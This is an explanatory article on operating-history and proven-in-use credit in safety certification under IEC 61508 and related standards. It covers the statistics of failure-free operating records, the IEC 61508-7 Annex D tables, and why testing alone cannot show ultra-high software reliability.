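# Operating-history credit and proven-in-use arguments in safety certification

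## What is operating-history credit?

Operating-history credit is the acceptance, in safety certification, of a record of past use as evidence that a device or program is safe enough for a given job. This record, the operating history, covers how long, where and how people used the item, and every failure in that use. It replaces or reduces the other evidence required, chiefly evidence about how engineers developed the item. Standards for industrial equipment, process plants, aircraft and road vehicles allow some form of this credit, under different names and conditions.

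A manufacturer might sell a valve controller, a small electronic unit with its own firmware that opens and closes a valve in a chemical plant. It built the controller for ordinary process control and followed no safety standard. Thousands of units have since run for years in many plants. A customer now wants to use the controller in a safety role, where it must shut the valve that feeds a vessel when the pressure in the vessel rises too high. The manufacturer has sales figures, service reports and very few complaints, but it lacks the specifications, reviews and test records that a safety standard would have required during development. Nobody can honestly produce those ten years late, so the manufacturer asks an assessor to accept the years of use in their place.

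Such requests arise in several situations. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists cases where plant users must supply safety information about components they already have, where users are replacing old equipment, and where designers of new plants cannot find an assessed device. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) adds products certified under a different standard, or for a lower level of safety than the new use requires. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls working for the US nuclear regulator from 2008 to 2010 on a supplier's claim that its software suited new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

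### Two routes to acceptance

The usual reference point is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic (E/E/PE) safety systems. Its second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), replaced the 1998 edition. National committees received a draft third edition with the same title (2025) for a vote in February 2025.

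*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, compares two routes a manufacturer can take to meet the standard. Route 1S is development to the standard. Engineers write down the safety requirements, design and program by approved methods, review and test at each stage, and keep the documents. More of these methods are compulsory at stricter grades of safety. Route 2S is proven in use. The item was not developed this way, but extensive operating experience indicates that it is safe.

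Development records are indirect evidence. They show what engineers did to keep faults out, and the assessor infers that few faults remain. IEC 61508 states in its introduction that the probability of failures from design faults cannot in general be quantified, but it allows a manufacturer to treat the numerical target as achieved once the item meets every requirement. This convention rests on industrial experience and judgement. An operating record is more direct evidence because it shows how often the finished item actually failed, but it covers only the use that took place.

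Operating history can replace only some of the requirements. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware…* (2025), a help page from a maker of automation equipment, reprints an explanation IEC wrote for the first edition. According to IEC, a proven-in-use claim can replace the design requirements against systematic failure (explained below). The maker of the valve controller would still have to meet the rules on redundancy, calculate the effect of hardware breakdowns, and show what the system does when it detects a fault.

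### Safety functions and the ways they fail

A safety function is an action that prevents or limits a hazardous event. IEC (2005) gives the example of a rotating blade under a cover, with an interlock that keeps the machine from running while the cover is open. The safety function is stopping the blade, and its safety integrity is the probability that the blade stops when someone needs it to.

A failure is always a failure to meet a stated requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes longer, the closing function has failed, even if the valve eventually closes. The paper also distinguishes dangerous failures, such as a valve staying open when it should shut, from safe failures, such as a valve shutting without cause, which interrupts production but doesn't affect safety. Dangerous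 failures are often hidden, because nobody notices that a valve cannot close until it is tested or needed in an emergency.

IEC 61508 has two classes of failure by cause, and every failure belongs to one or the other:

- A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. Parts degrade at different speeds, so across many units the rate is fairly predictable although the moment is not. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, who quotes the standard's definitions, glosses "random" here as meaning only that "your kit breaks".
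- A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause such as a wrong specification, a programming mistake or a bad installation procedure. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it.

In the valve controller, a corroded contact would cause a random hardware failure, which a technician could fix by replacing the unit. Firmware that mishandles an unusual pressure reading would cause a systematic failure. Replacing the unit would not fix this, because every copy of that firmware has the same fault.

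Software has no parts to corrode, so its failures are all systematic. This makes it odd to talk of a software failure *rate* at all. Schäbe and Braband go further and insist that software does not fail; only the physical system that runs it can. They model a program as a fixed mapping from its inputs to its output:

A<sub>n</sub> = F(E<sub>n</sub>, E<sub>n−1</sub>, …, E<sub>1</sub>)

Here E<sub>1</sub> to E<sub>n</sub> are the inputs so far and A<sub>n</sub> is the resulting output. The same sequence of inputs always gives the same output. The sequences that give an incorrect output form a set N, and a program has a fault if N is not empty. The program stays the same from day to day while its inputs vary, and it fails when it happens to receive a sequence in N.

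The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its use. Let Q(e) be the relative frequency with which a particular use produces the input sequence e. The chance of a failure on one occasion is then the sum of Q(e) over all the sequences in N. The program determines N, while the plant, the operators and the environment determine Q, which is the operational profile, so two plants can run identical controllers and have quite different failure rates.

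One of Schäbe and Braband's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults took effect only when an operator typed a particular unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so although the fault had been there from the start, the chance of triggering it presumably rose as they gained experience.

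According to the notes in IEC 61508, systematic failures are hard to quantify accurately because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. Schäbe and Braband use a limit theorem to argue that statistics can still handle such failures. They assume that the environment triggers faults at random, that each fault rarely shows itself, that faults act independently, that operators restart the system after a failure, and that neither the software nor its conditions of use change. The failures then approximately follow a Poisson process, the model engineers use for hardware with a constant failure rate. The argument is sound under these assumptions, but a real installation may not satisfy them. Schäbe and Braband themselves described IEC 61508's statistical annex on software as controversial.

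### Demands, failure probabilities and SILs

A demand is an occasion when a safety function must act. For the valve controller, each dangerous rise in pressure is a demand. Engineers measure a function that acts rarely by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. For a function that acts often or runs all the time, they use the expected frequency of dangerous failures per hour (pfh). The dividing line is an average of one demand a year.

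IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of tolerable failure in both modes. The figures below come from Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on the standard.

| SIL | Low demand: pfd | High demand or continuous: pfh |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
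| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a pfd of 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band. Such a function may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If a demand arises once a year, the hazardous event gets past the function about once in 200 years. In continuous mode, a SIL 4 function must average more than 100 million hours between dangerous failures, which is over 11,000 years. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though railway signalling relies on it. The bottom of the SIL 4 band is the lowest target failure rate the standard permits for a single system. The committee regarded it as the best that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

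A SIL applies to a whole safety function. The valve controller performs that function together with a pressure sensor and a valve, so it can use up only part of the permitted failure probability. As well as lowering the permitted failure probability, a higher SIL brings stricter requirements for design methods, tools and procedures.

A clean record never proves a failure probability of zero, so an assessor claims an upper bound at a stated confidence level. Suppose the controller fails, on average, once in 100 demands. It would still have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure (0.99 to the power of 100), so 100 clean demands are weak evidence. Its chance of getting through 300 is only about 5%. After 300 clean demands, an assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 100. This means that a controller with a worse pfd would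 have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record, not that the controller has a 95% probability of being safe. The same reasoning applies to the SIL bands, where the number of hours required quickly becomes very large.

### The names in four standards

Engineers in different industries have different names for operating-history credit, and different people make the claim.

| Standard | Name | Who makes the claim | What the record replaces |
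|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (general) | Proven in use | Manufacturer | Design requirements against systematic failure |
| IEC 61511 (process plants) | Prior use | Plant operator | Evidence that the device's maker followed IEC 61508 |
| DO-178C (airborne software) | Product service history | Applicant for certification | Some of the usual evidence about development and verification |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Proven in use | Car maker | Some or all of the development evidence for a reused part |

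The available evidence depends on who makes the claim. A manufacturer may have units at hundreds of sites, but Lundteigen points out that it may depend on its customers to collect the failure data. A plant operator knows its own operating conditions and maintenance records much better, but usually has far fewer units. The operator can hand the assessment to a supplier or contractor, but according to the 61508 Association it keeps overall responsibility. As defined in *Prior use*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, prior use relieves an operator of having to apply the IEC 61508 techniques for avoiding systematic faults.

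Analog Devices notes that "proven in use" statistics have different purposes in the two standards. Under IEC 61508 they are meant to show that systematic faults are rare enough, whereas under ISO 26262 they are meant to show that the combined rate of systematic and random hardware failures is low enough.

### The argument in four premises

Beneath the different names, the inference is much the same. For the valve controller it has four premises:

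1. The item is the same. The controller on offer matches the units in the record, including its hardware and firmware versions.
2. The use is the same. The new safety role gives the controller the same kinds of inputs and conditions, about as often, as the recorded use did.
3. The failures were all seen. Whenever a unit failed in a way that matters, somebody noticed and recorded it.
4. There was enough use. The hours or demands in the record are numerous enough to support the target at the chosen confidence level.

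If all four premises are true, the assessor may conclude that the controller will fail in its new role no more often than the target allows, but any of them can be false.

Schäbe and Braband arrive at nearly the same list from their limit theorem: similar components, similar and representative environments, and a record of every failure and all operating time. They say these are the textbook requirements for a good statistical sample.

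A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* objects that a proven-in-use claim is an argument by analogy. The item worked in one situation, the next situation is like it, so the item will work there too. The argument depends on what "like" means, and someone who knew exactly which similarities mattered could argue from those directly, without the analogy. The objection is strong where "similar use" means only that both sites are chemical plants. It is weaker against the statistical form of the argument, where "like" means that the same inputs and conditions occur at the same relative frequencies. An assessor can at least partly check that by comparing the two operational profiles, without knowing where the faults in the firmware lie.

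## How many failure-free hours does a claim need?

An assessor can calculate whether an item has had enough use to support the claim. The calculation assumes the argument's other premises: the item and its use stay the same, its failure rate is constant, and somebody recorded every failure.

### The bound for a clean record

Suppose a safety function fails on any one demand with probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a confidence level C, say 0.95, and looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 1 − C chance:

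(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

A worse p would have made the clean record less likely still, so this value is the upper bound. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the formula becomes

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

To claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of no more than 1 in 1,000, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%. These figures come from multiplying −ln(0.05) = 2.996 and −ln(0.01) = 4.605 by 1,000.

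A function that runs continuously has no separate demands to count, but the same reasoning works if the assessor cuts the operating time T into m short slices. With a failure rate of λ per hour, each slice has a failure chance of λT/m. The chance that no slice contains a failure is (1 − λT/m)<sup>m</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−λT</sup> as the slices get shorter. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that digital control functions really do work in slices, since they typically sample their inputs hundreds of times a second. The bound follows as before:

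e<sup>−λT</sup> = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To claim a failure rate no higher than λ per hour, a manufacturer needs about 3.0/λ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6/λ for 99%. Since 1/λ is the mean time between failures, at 95% confidence the failure-free record has to be about three times as long as the mean time the manufacturer wants to claim.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the required failure-free hours by about half, whereas a target failure rate ten times lower requires ten times the hours.

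### Records that contain failures

If the item failed f times, the assessor looks for the rate at which f or fewer failures would have had only a 1 − C chance. The number of failures in time T follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT, so the equation is

e<sup>−λT</sup> × (1 + λT + (λT)²/2! + … + (λT)<sup>f</sup>/f!) = 1 − C

With f = 0 only the first term remains, which is the clean-record formula again. For larger f the solution comes from a standard statistical table, the chi-squared distribution, which any spreadsheet can also calculate:

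λ = χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2T

Here χ²(C; 2f + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. At 95% confidence it is 5.991 for no failures, half of which is the familiar 2.996, and 9.488 for one failure, half of which is 4.744. One failure therefore raises the hours needed for the same claim by almost 60%. Analog Devices quotes this formula from ISO 26262, rearranged to give the required hours.

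Dividing the number of failures by the operating hours gives an estimate of the failure rate, which Analog Devices considers good enough when there are about ten or more failures. Ten failures in 100 million hours give an estimate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the 95% upper bound is still 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### An example with 2,000 controllers

Suppose that 2,000 of the valve controllers have each run around the clock for two years. At 8,760 hours a year, that makes 3.5 × 10⁷ hours. The formula gives these upper bounds on the rate of dangerous failure per hour:

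| Dangerous failures in the record | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 95% confidence, a single dangerous failure raises the bound above 10⁻⁷, the line between SIL 3 and SIL 2. The choice of confidence level matters even more. At 70%, the level in the car standard ISO 26262, the bound for the same failure-free record is only two fifths of the 95% figure, because the assessor has accepted a larger risk that the controllers' good record is due to luck.

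These hours support a claim about continuous control. For a shutdown function, the evidence is the number of demands, and the time spent waiting between them does not count. If each controller had instead protected a vessel whose pressure rose dangerously once a year, the same two years would contain only 4,000 demands. With no failures, the 95% bound on the pfd would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the pressure rose dangerously once in ten years, there would be 400 demands and the bound would be ten times higher, at 7.5 × 10⁻³.

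### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 turns the clean-record formulas into a table for existing software. IEC offers the annex as optional guidance and warns that only people competent in statistical analysis should use it. All the figures in the table apply to operation without a failure.

| SIL | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
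| 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

These figures come from the 2000 text. Ladkin (2016) described the annex as unchanged since 1997 in his slide talk *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (his paper with Littlewood has the same title). The hours that Analog Devices works out from the 2010 edition also match these figures.

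IEC suggests that a manufacturer could use such a record to raise a product's grade over time. For example, software built to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation in many applications. The fleet of 2,000 controllers has enough failure-free hours for SIL 2, but it would need about 17 years to collect the 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 3.

### Why some accounts ask for ten times fewer hours

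The figures in Ladkin and Littlewood's tables are one-tenth of IEC's at every level and in both modes. For a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2, they list 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95% confidence, while IEC lists 3 × 10⁷ for SIL 2. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) explicitly matches the smaller figures to the SILs.

Both sides use the same formula with different values of λ. The SIL 2 band runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. IEC divides 3.0 by the lower end, and Ladkin and Littlewood divide it by the upper end. The worked examples in the annex confirm IEC's choice. They give 30,000 failure-free test cases for SIL 3 at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the lower end of the SIL 3 band. Analog Devices therefore reads the table correctly.

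The difference can change the outcome of a claim. With a clean record, the 2,000 controllers have enough hours for SIL 3 by Ladkin and Littlewood's figures but only enough for SIL 2 by IEC's. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves discuss a client who wants SIL 3 for an operating system with about 10⁸ failure-free hours, and they call this far more than required. IEC's table asks for three times as much. (They reject the client's claim anyway, because of how the operating system's inputs vary.)

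The definition of a SIL favours using the upper limit. A function with a dangerous failure rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is inside the SIL 2 band, so an assessor who only needs to show that a function meets at least SIL 2 needs about 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours. The same gap appears in the demand figures as a difference in risk reduction. According to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a SIL 2 function reduces risk by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. Ladkin and Littlewood's 300 demands support a factor of 100, while IEC's 3,000 support a factor of 1,000.

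Analog Devices suggests that IEC's choice may simply be cautious, or may reflect that the item is only one part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the permitted failure rate. The second reason fits the valve controller better, because the controller shares the permitted failure rate with a sensor and a valve, but a fixed tenth is a crude allowance. Analog Devices also says that a designer who has calculated that the function needs a rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour could argue for using that number, which would require about 5.7 million failure-free hours instead of 30 million.

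It seems safer to work out the item's own target rate and put that into the formula than to look up a SIL. This also avoids a gap that Ladkin points out in IEC 61508, which sets numerical targets for whole safety functions but no explicit ones for software. He and Littlewood argue that the software still inherits a reliability requirement from the function it serves.

The draft third edition may remove the ambiguity. IEC has rewritten Annex D, replacing the table titled by SIL with tables titled by failure probability per demand and per hour. Ladkin had said that one aim of his work with Littlewood was to contribute to such a revision.

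Analog Devices also makes an arithmetic error when it converts hours into demands. It assumes one demand a year and rounds a year to 10,000 hours, but then converts 30 million hours into 30,000 demands instead of 3,000. The correct figure matches IEC's table for SIL 2, so a manufacturer who used the article's number would collect ten times as many demands as necessary. The conversion is also unnecessary, because the demand formula gives 3,000 directly from a pfd of 10⁻³.

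### What the bound does and does not mean

With no failures, the bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ depends only on the hours and the confidence level. A perfect controller and a mediocre one that was lucky for two years would both get this number, so it is not an estimate of how often the controllers fail.

It also does not guarantee a future without failures. If the true rate were exactly 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, the same fleet would average three dangerous failures over the next two years. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes nearly 500,000 failure-free hours as giving 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. The 99% confidence actually applies to a *mean* of at least 100,000 hours between failures. Software with exactly that mean has only a 37% chance of running for its next 100,000 hours without a failure.

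A failure rate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour corresponds to a mean of more than 1,300 years between failures, but that isn't how long a unit will last. Analog Devices stresses that such figures describe a large batch of units within their rated life, perhaps 20 years. After that, the hardware wears out and the failure rate rises.

The chance that software has a claimed property depends partly on how common good and bad products are to begin with. The confidence calculation leaves this out, so strictly it doesn't support Ladkin and Littlewood's explanation of 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property. Suppose that every controller on the market is either good, with 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or bad, with 10⁻⁷. Over 3.5 × 10⁷ hours, a good product has a 70% chance of a clean record and a bad one a 3% chance. If half of all products are bad, about 4% of those with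 clean records are bad. If nine in ten are bad, the share rises to 28%, although the record and the confidence level are the same. An assessor who wants a probability that the product is safe therefore needs some judgement about it from outside the operating record.

### Does the count restart after a repair?

Real records often contain a failure that the manufacturer has since fixed. IEC's table doesn't cover such records, because the annex requires that no failure occurs and that the software version being offered is identical to the version in the record.

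After a random hardware failure, replacing the broken unit leaves the design unchanged, so the count can continue with f = 1. The bound for the 2,000 controllers is then 1.35 × 10⁻⁷.

A firmware fault is harder to deal with, because the repair changes every copy and the hours already logged were on the old firmware. An Analog Devices article reports that some people consider any systematic failure unacceptable and think the manufacturer should fix the cause and restart the count, so that f, the number of failures, is always zero. The author sees many problems with this view, including the difficulty of deciding whether a field failure was systematic. A manufacturer close to its target would have an obvious incentive to classify the failure as random.

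Restarting the count after a repair also puts a manufacturer who fixes the fault at a disadvantage. That manufacturer loses the whole record, while one who leaves the fault in place keeps 3.5 × 10⁷ hours and a bound of 1.35 × 10⁻⁷. The manufacturer who made the repair can argue that the new firmware is no worse than the old. If that is true, the old bound, which counts the failure, still holds for the new version. But the old hours cannot show that the repair worked and introduced no new fault, so the manufacturer needs other evidence for that, such as a review of the change and new tests.

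The manufacturer should not keep the hours and drop the failure because the fault has been fixed, since any manufacturer that fixed every fault it found would then have a clean record, however bad the product. Suppose the firmware contains 20 independent faults, each causing a dangerous failure at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and engineers correct each fault throughout the fleet as soon as it appears. In 3.5 × 10⁷ hours, about six faults will appear and 14 will remain, leaving a true rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Counting all six failures gives a bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the true rate, while counting none gives 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is below it.

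Whether restarting the count after a failure is stricter than continuing it depends on when the failure comes. To claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, the fleet needs 1.7 years of running without a failure, or 2.7 years with one. If the failure comes at the end of the second year, continuing the count takes another eight or nine months and restarting takes 20. If it comes after three months, restarting is quicker by about nine months. A manufacturer who waits to see when the failure comes and then picks the quicker rule no longer has 95% confidence, so the assessor should fix the rule in advance.

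Restarting the count also discards evidence against the product. The failure showed that development had let a dangerous fault through, which is a reason to expect others, but the new count leaves that evidence out. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a 2013 paper by Bishop that keeps the history. It accounts for engineers correcting software once they detect a failure, and derives an upper limit on the expected number of failures and accidents. A SIL is defined by an hourly rate instead, so a manufacturer could not simply substitute this limit for the figures in Annex D.

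## Why can testing alone not show ultra-high reliability?

A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many failure-free hours, so for a strict enough target, no test can be long enough. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined this problem for the most demanding systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10⁷ hours. Their main example is a system with a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours.

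### Test times for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹

In life testing, engineers run several copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when each one fails. Suppose the copies only just meet the target, and testers replace any copy that fails. With a mean time to failure of μ, the expected time until n copies have produced r failures is

expected test time = μ × r / n

Butler and Finelli set r to 1, which gives the shortest possible test:

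| Copies on test | Expected hours | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 1.14 million |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 114,000 |
| 100 | 10⁸ | 11,400 |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ | 114 |

Even these times are too short, because the zero-failure formula requires three times as many hours for 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten fault-tolerant computers.

Regulators cannot easily relax such a target to make it testable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the US limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for equipment on civil airliners. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying roughly 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, a system that just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, and if ten of them just meet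 the limit, the chance rises to about 65%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore consider the requirement reasonable, even though nobody can confirm it by testing.

### Slow systems are an exception

Every input gives a program another opportunity to fail, so a system that receives few inputs needs fewer tests. Let K be the number of inputs per hour, t the length of the mission in hours, P the permitted probability of failure and R the hours needed to test one input. Butler and Finelli's formula is then

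expected test time ≈ R × K × t / P

A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the formula gives a total testing time of 1.14 million years, as before. The total falls to 31.7 years for a system that receives one input an hour, 1.32 years for one input a day, and 16 days for one input a month.

Butler and Finelli do not expect this to help much. Designers cannot choose K, because the system's job determines it. Slower systems also tend to do more computing for each input, which makes R larger. Testers must also check every answer, which can take longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli conclude that the systems that benefit are usually not real-time systems.

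Many safety functions do benefit, however. The valve controller's shutdown function might face one dangerous rise in pressure a year, while a simulated rise might take ten seconds. At that speed, testers would need about 13 hours to run the 4,600 demands required to claim a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, the software-based primary protection system needed a pfd of only 10⁻³ or better, because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence, according to *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022).

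### What a clean record predicts

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini ask how likely a program is to keep running without a failure, given that it has already run for t₀ hours without one. Answering this requires a prior, a statement of what the observer believed before the test. To represent complete ignorance, they treat every failure rate λ as equally likely. After the clean record, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e<sup>−λt₀</sup>. A program with rate λ gets through the next t hours with probability e<sup>−λt</sup>, and averaging this over all values of λ gives

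P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e<sup>−λt</sup> t₀e<sup>−λt₀</sup> dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When the further running time, t, equals the failure-free time already observed, t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To have an even chance of running for another 10⁹ hours without a failure, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without one.

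This prior is only one way to express ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini call it rather unrealistic. They therefore also work backwards from a desired conclusion to the prior that would support it. In their example, the program must have a 50% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours, but it has been tested for only 10³ hours. One prior that just reaches the required 50% gives the program a 46% chance before the test begins. The test adds only the remaining four percentage points, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

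### Why finding and fixing faults does not help enough

Testers usually repair the faults they find, and the program then fails less often. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the sequence of failures and predicts the failure rate after the latest repair. A steady trend might support a stronger reliability claim than the final version's own short test record.

Butler and Finelli fitted a log-linear model, in which each repair divides the failure probability by the same factor, to data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, and the fitted factor was about four. At ten inputs a second, a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission is equivalent to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Under the model, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that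 target. The 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The calculation favors the growth model because it assumes that the fitted line stays straight for more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the last data point.

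The same difficulty appears at ordinary levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini applied a growth model to failures from the testing of a command and control system. These are some of their results, with both times in the same units:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 392.5 | 32.0 |
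| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896.4 | 63.0 |

Between the 40th and the 120th failure, the total test time grew almost ninefold but the mean time to failure only tripled. This is probably because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of execution.

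Repairs can also introduce new faults. Most reliability growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for a safety-critical program, because one bad repair could make it far less reliable. In some large systems, a repair eventually became as likely to make the software worse as to improve it.

### Why several versions may fail together

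Engineers protect systems against hardware failure by installing several units and taking a majority vote of their outputs. To do the same for software, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. With three versions, the voter outputs a wrong answer only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. If the versions fail independently, any given pair fails together with probability 10⁻¹², so with three pairs the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of its executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is in Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range. Testers could check each version's failure rate in about five weeks. But without independence, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour with the same individual failure rates.

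Butler and Finelli therefore look for a way to confirm independence. They write the chance that versions A and B fail together as

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)]

Two versions fail independently if the probability that both fail equals P(A)P(B), the product of their individual failure probabilities. Testers can estimate P(A) and P(B) separately, but to show that the joint probability is close enough to this product, they have to measure how often the versions fail together. Joint failures must be at least as rare as the system failures that the target permits, so measuring them takes as long as the original life test.

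A shorter test can be badly misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours. If the versions failed independently, a pair would fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but suppose the true rate of joint failure is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

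Experiments at lower levels of reliability give good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, which Littlewood and Strigini take from work by Littlewood and Miller, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose two teams work separately, 1% of inputs are hard, and each team's version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on one in 10,000.

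Using several versions of a program can still be worthwhile. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite Hatton's estimate, from Knight and Leveson's data, that three versions with a majority vote were 5 to 9 times more reliable than one. This improvement is far smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. Daniels and Tudor also point out that several versions do not protect against a mistake in the requirements, because every team works from the same ones.

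### Aviation guidance sets no failure rate for software

Aviation regulators accept that they cannot measure such low failure rates for software. Under DO-178C, developing software to one of theguidance's levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The guidance relies on development assurance, which is evidence that engineers specified, built and checked the software with enough care. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the guidance has 71 objectives for the most critical software, Level A, and 26 for Level D. In a response to comments on a proposed rule change, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explained how this approach fits with numerical safety targets. For development errors, EASA translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process.

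The main argument for this approach is its record. Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to this guidance failed to implement its requirements correctly. They acknowledge that this excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were unsafe. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that developers implement requirements correctly than that the whole system is safe.

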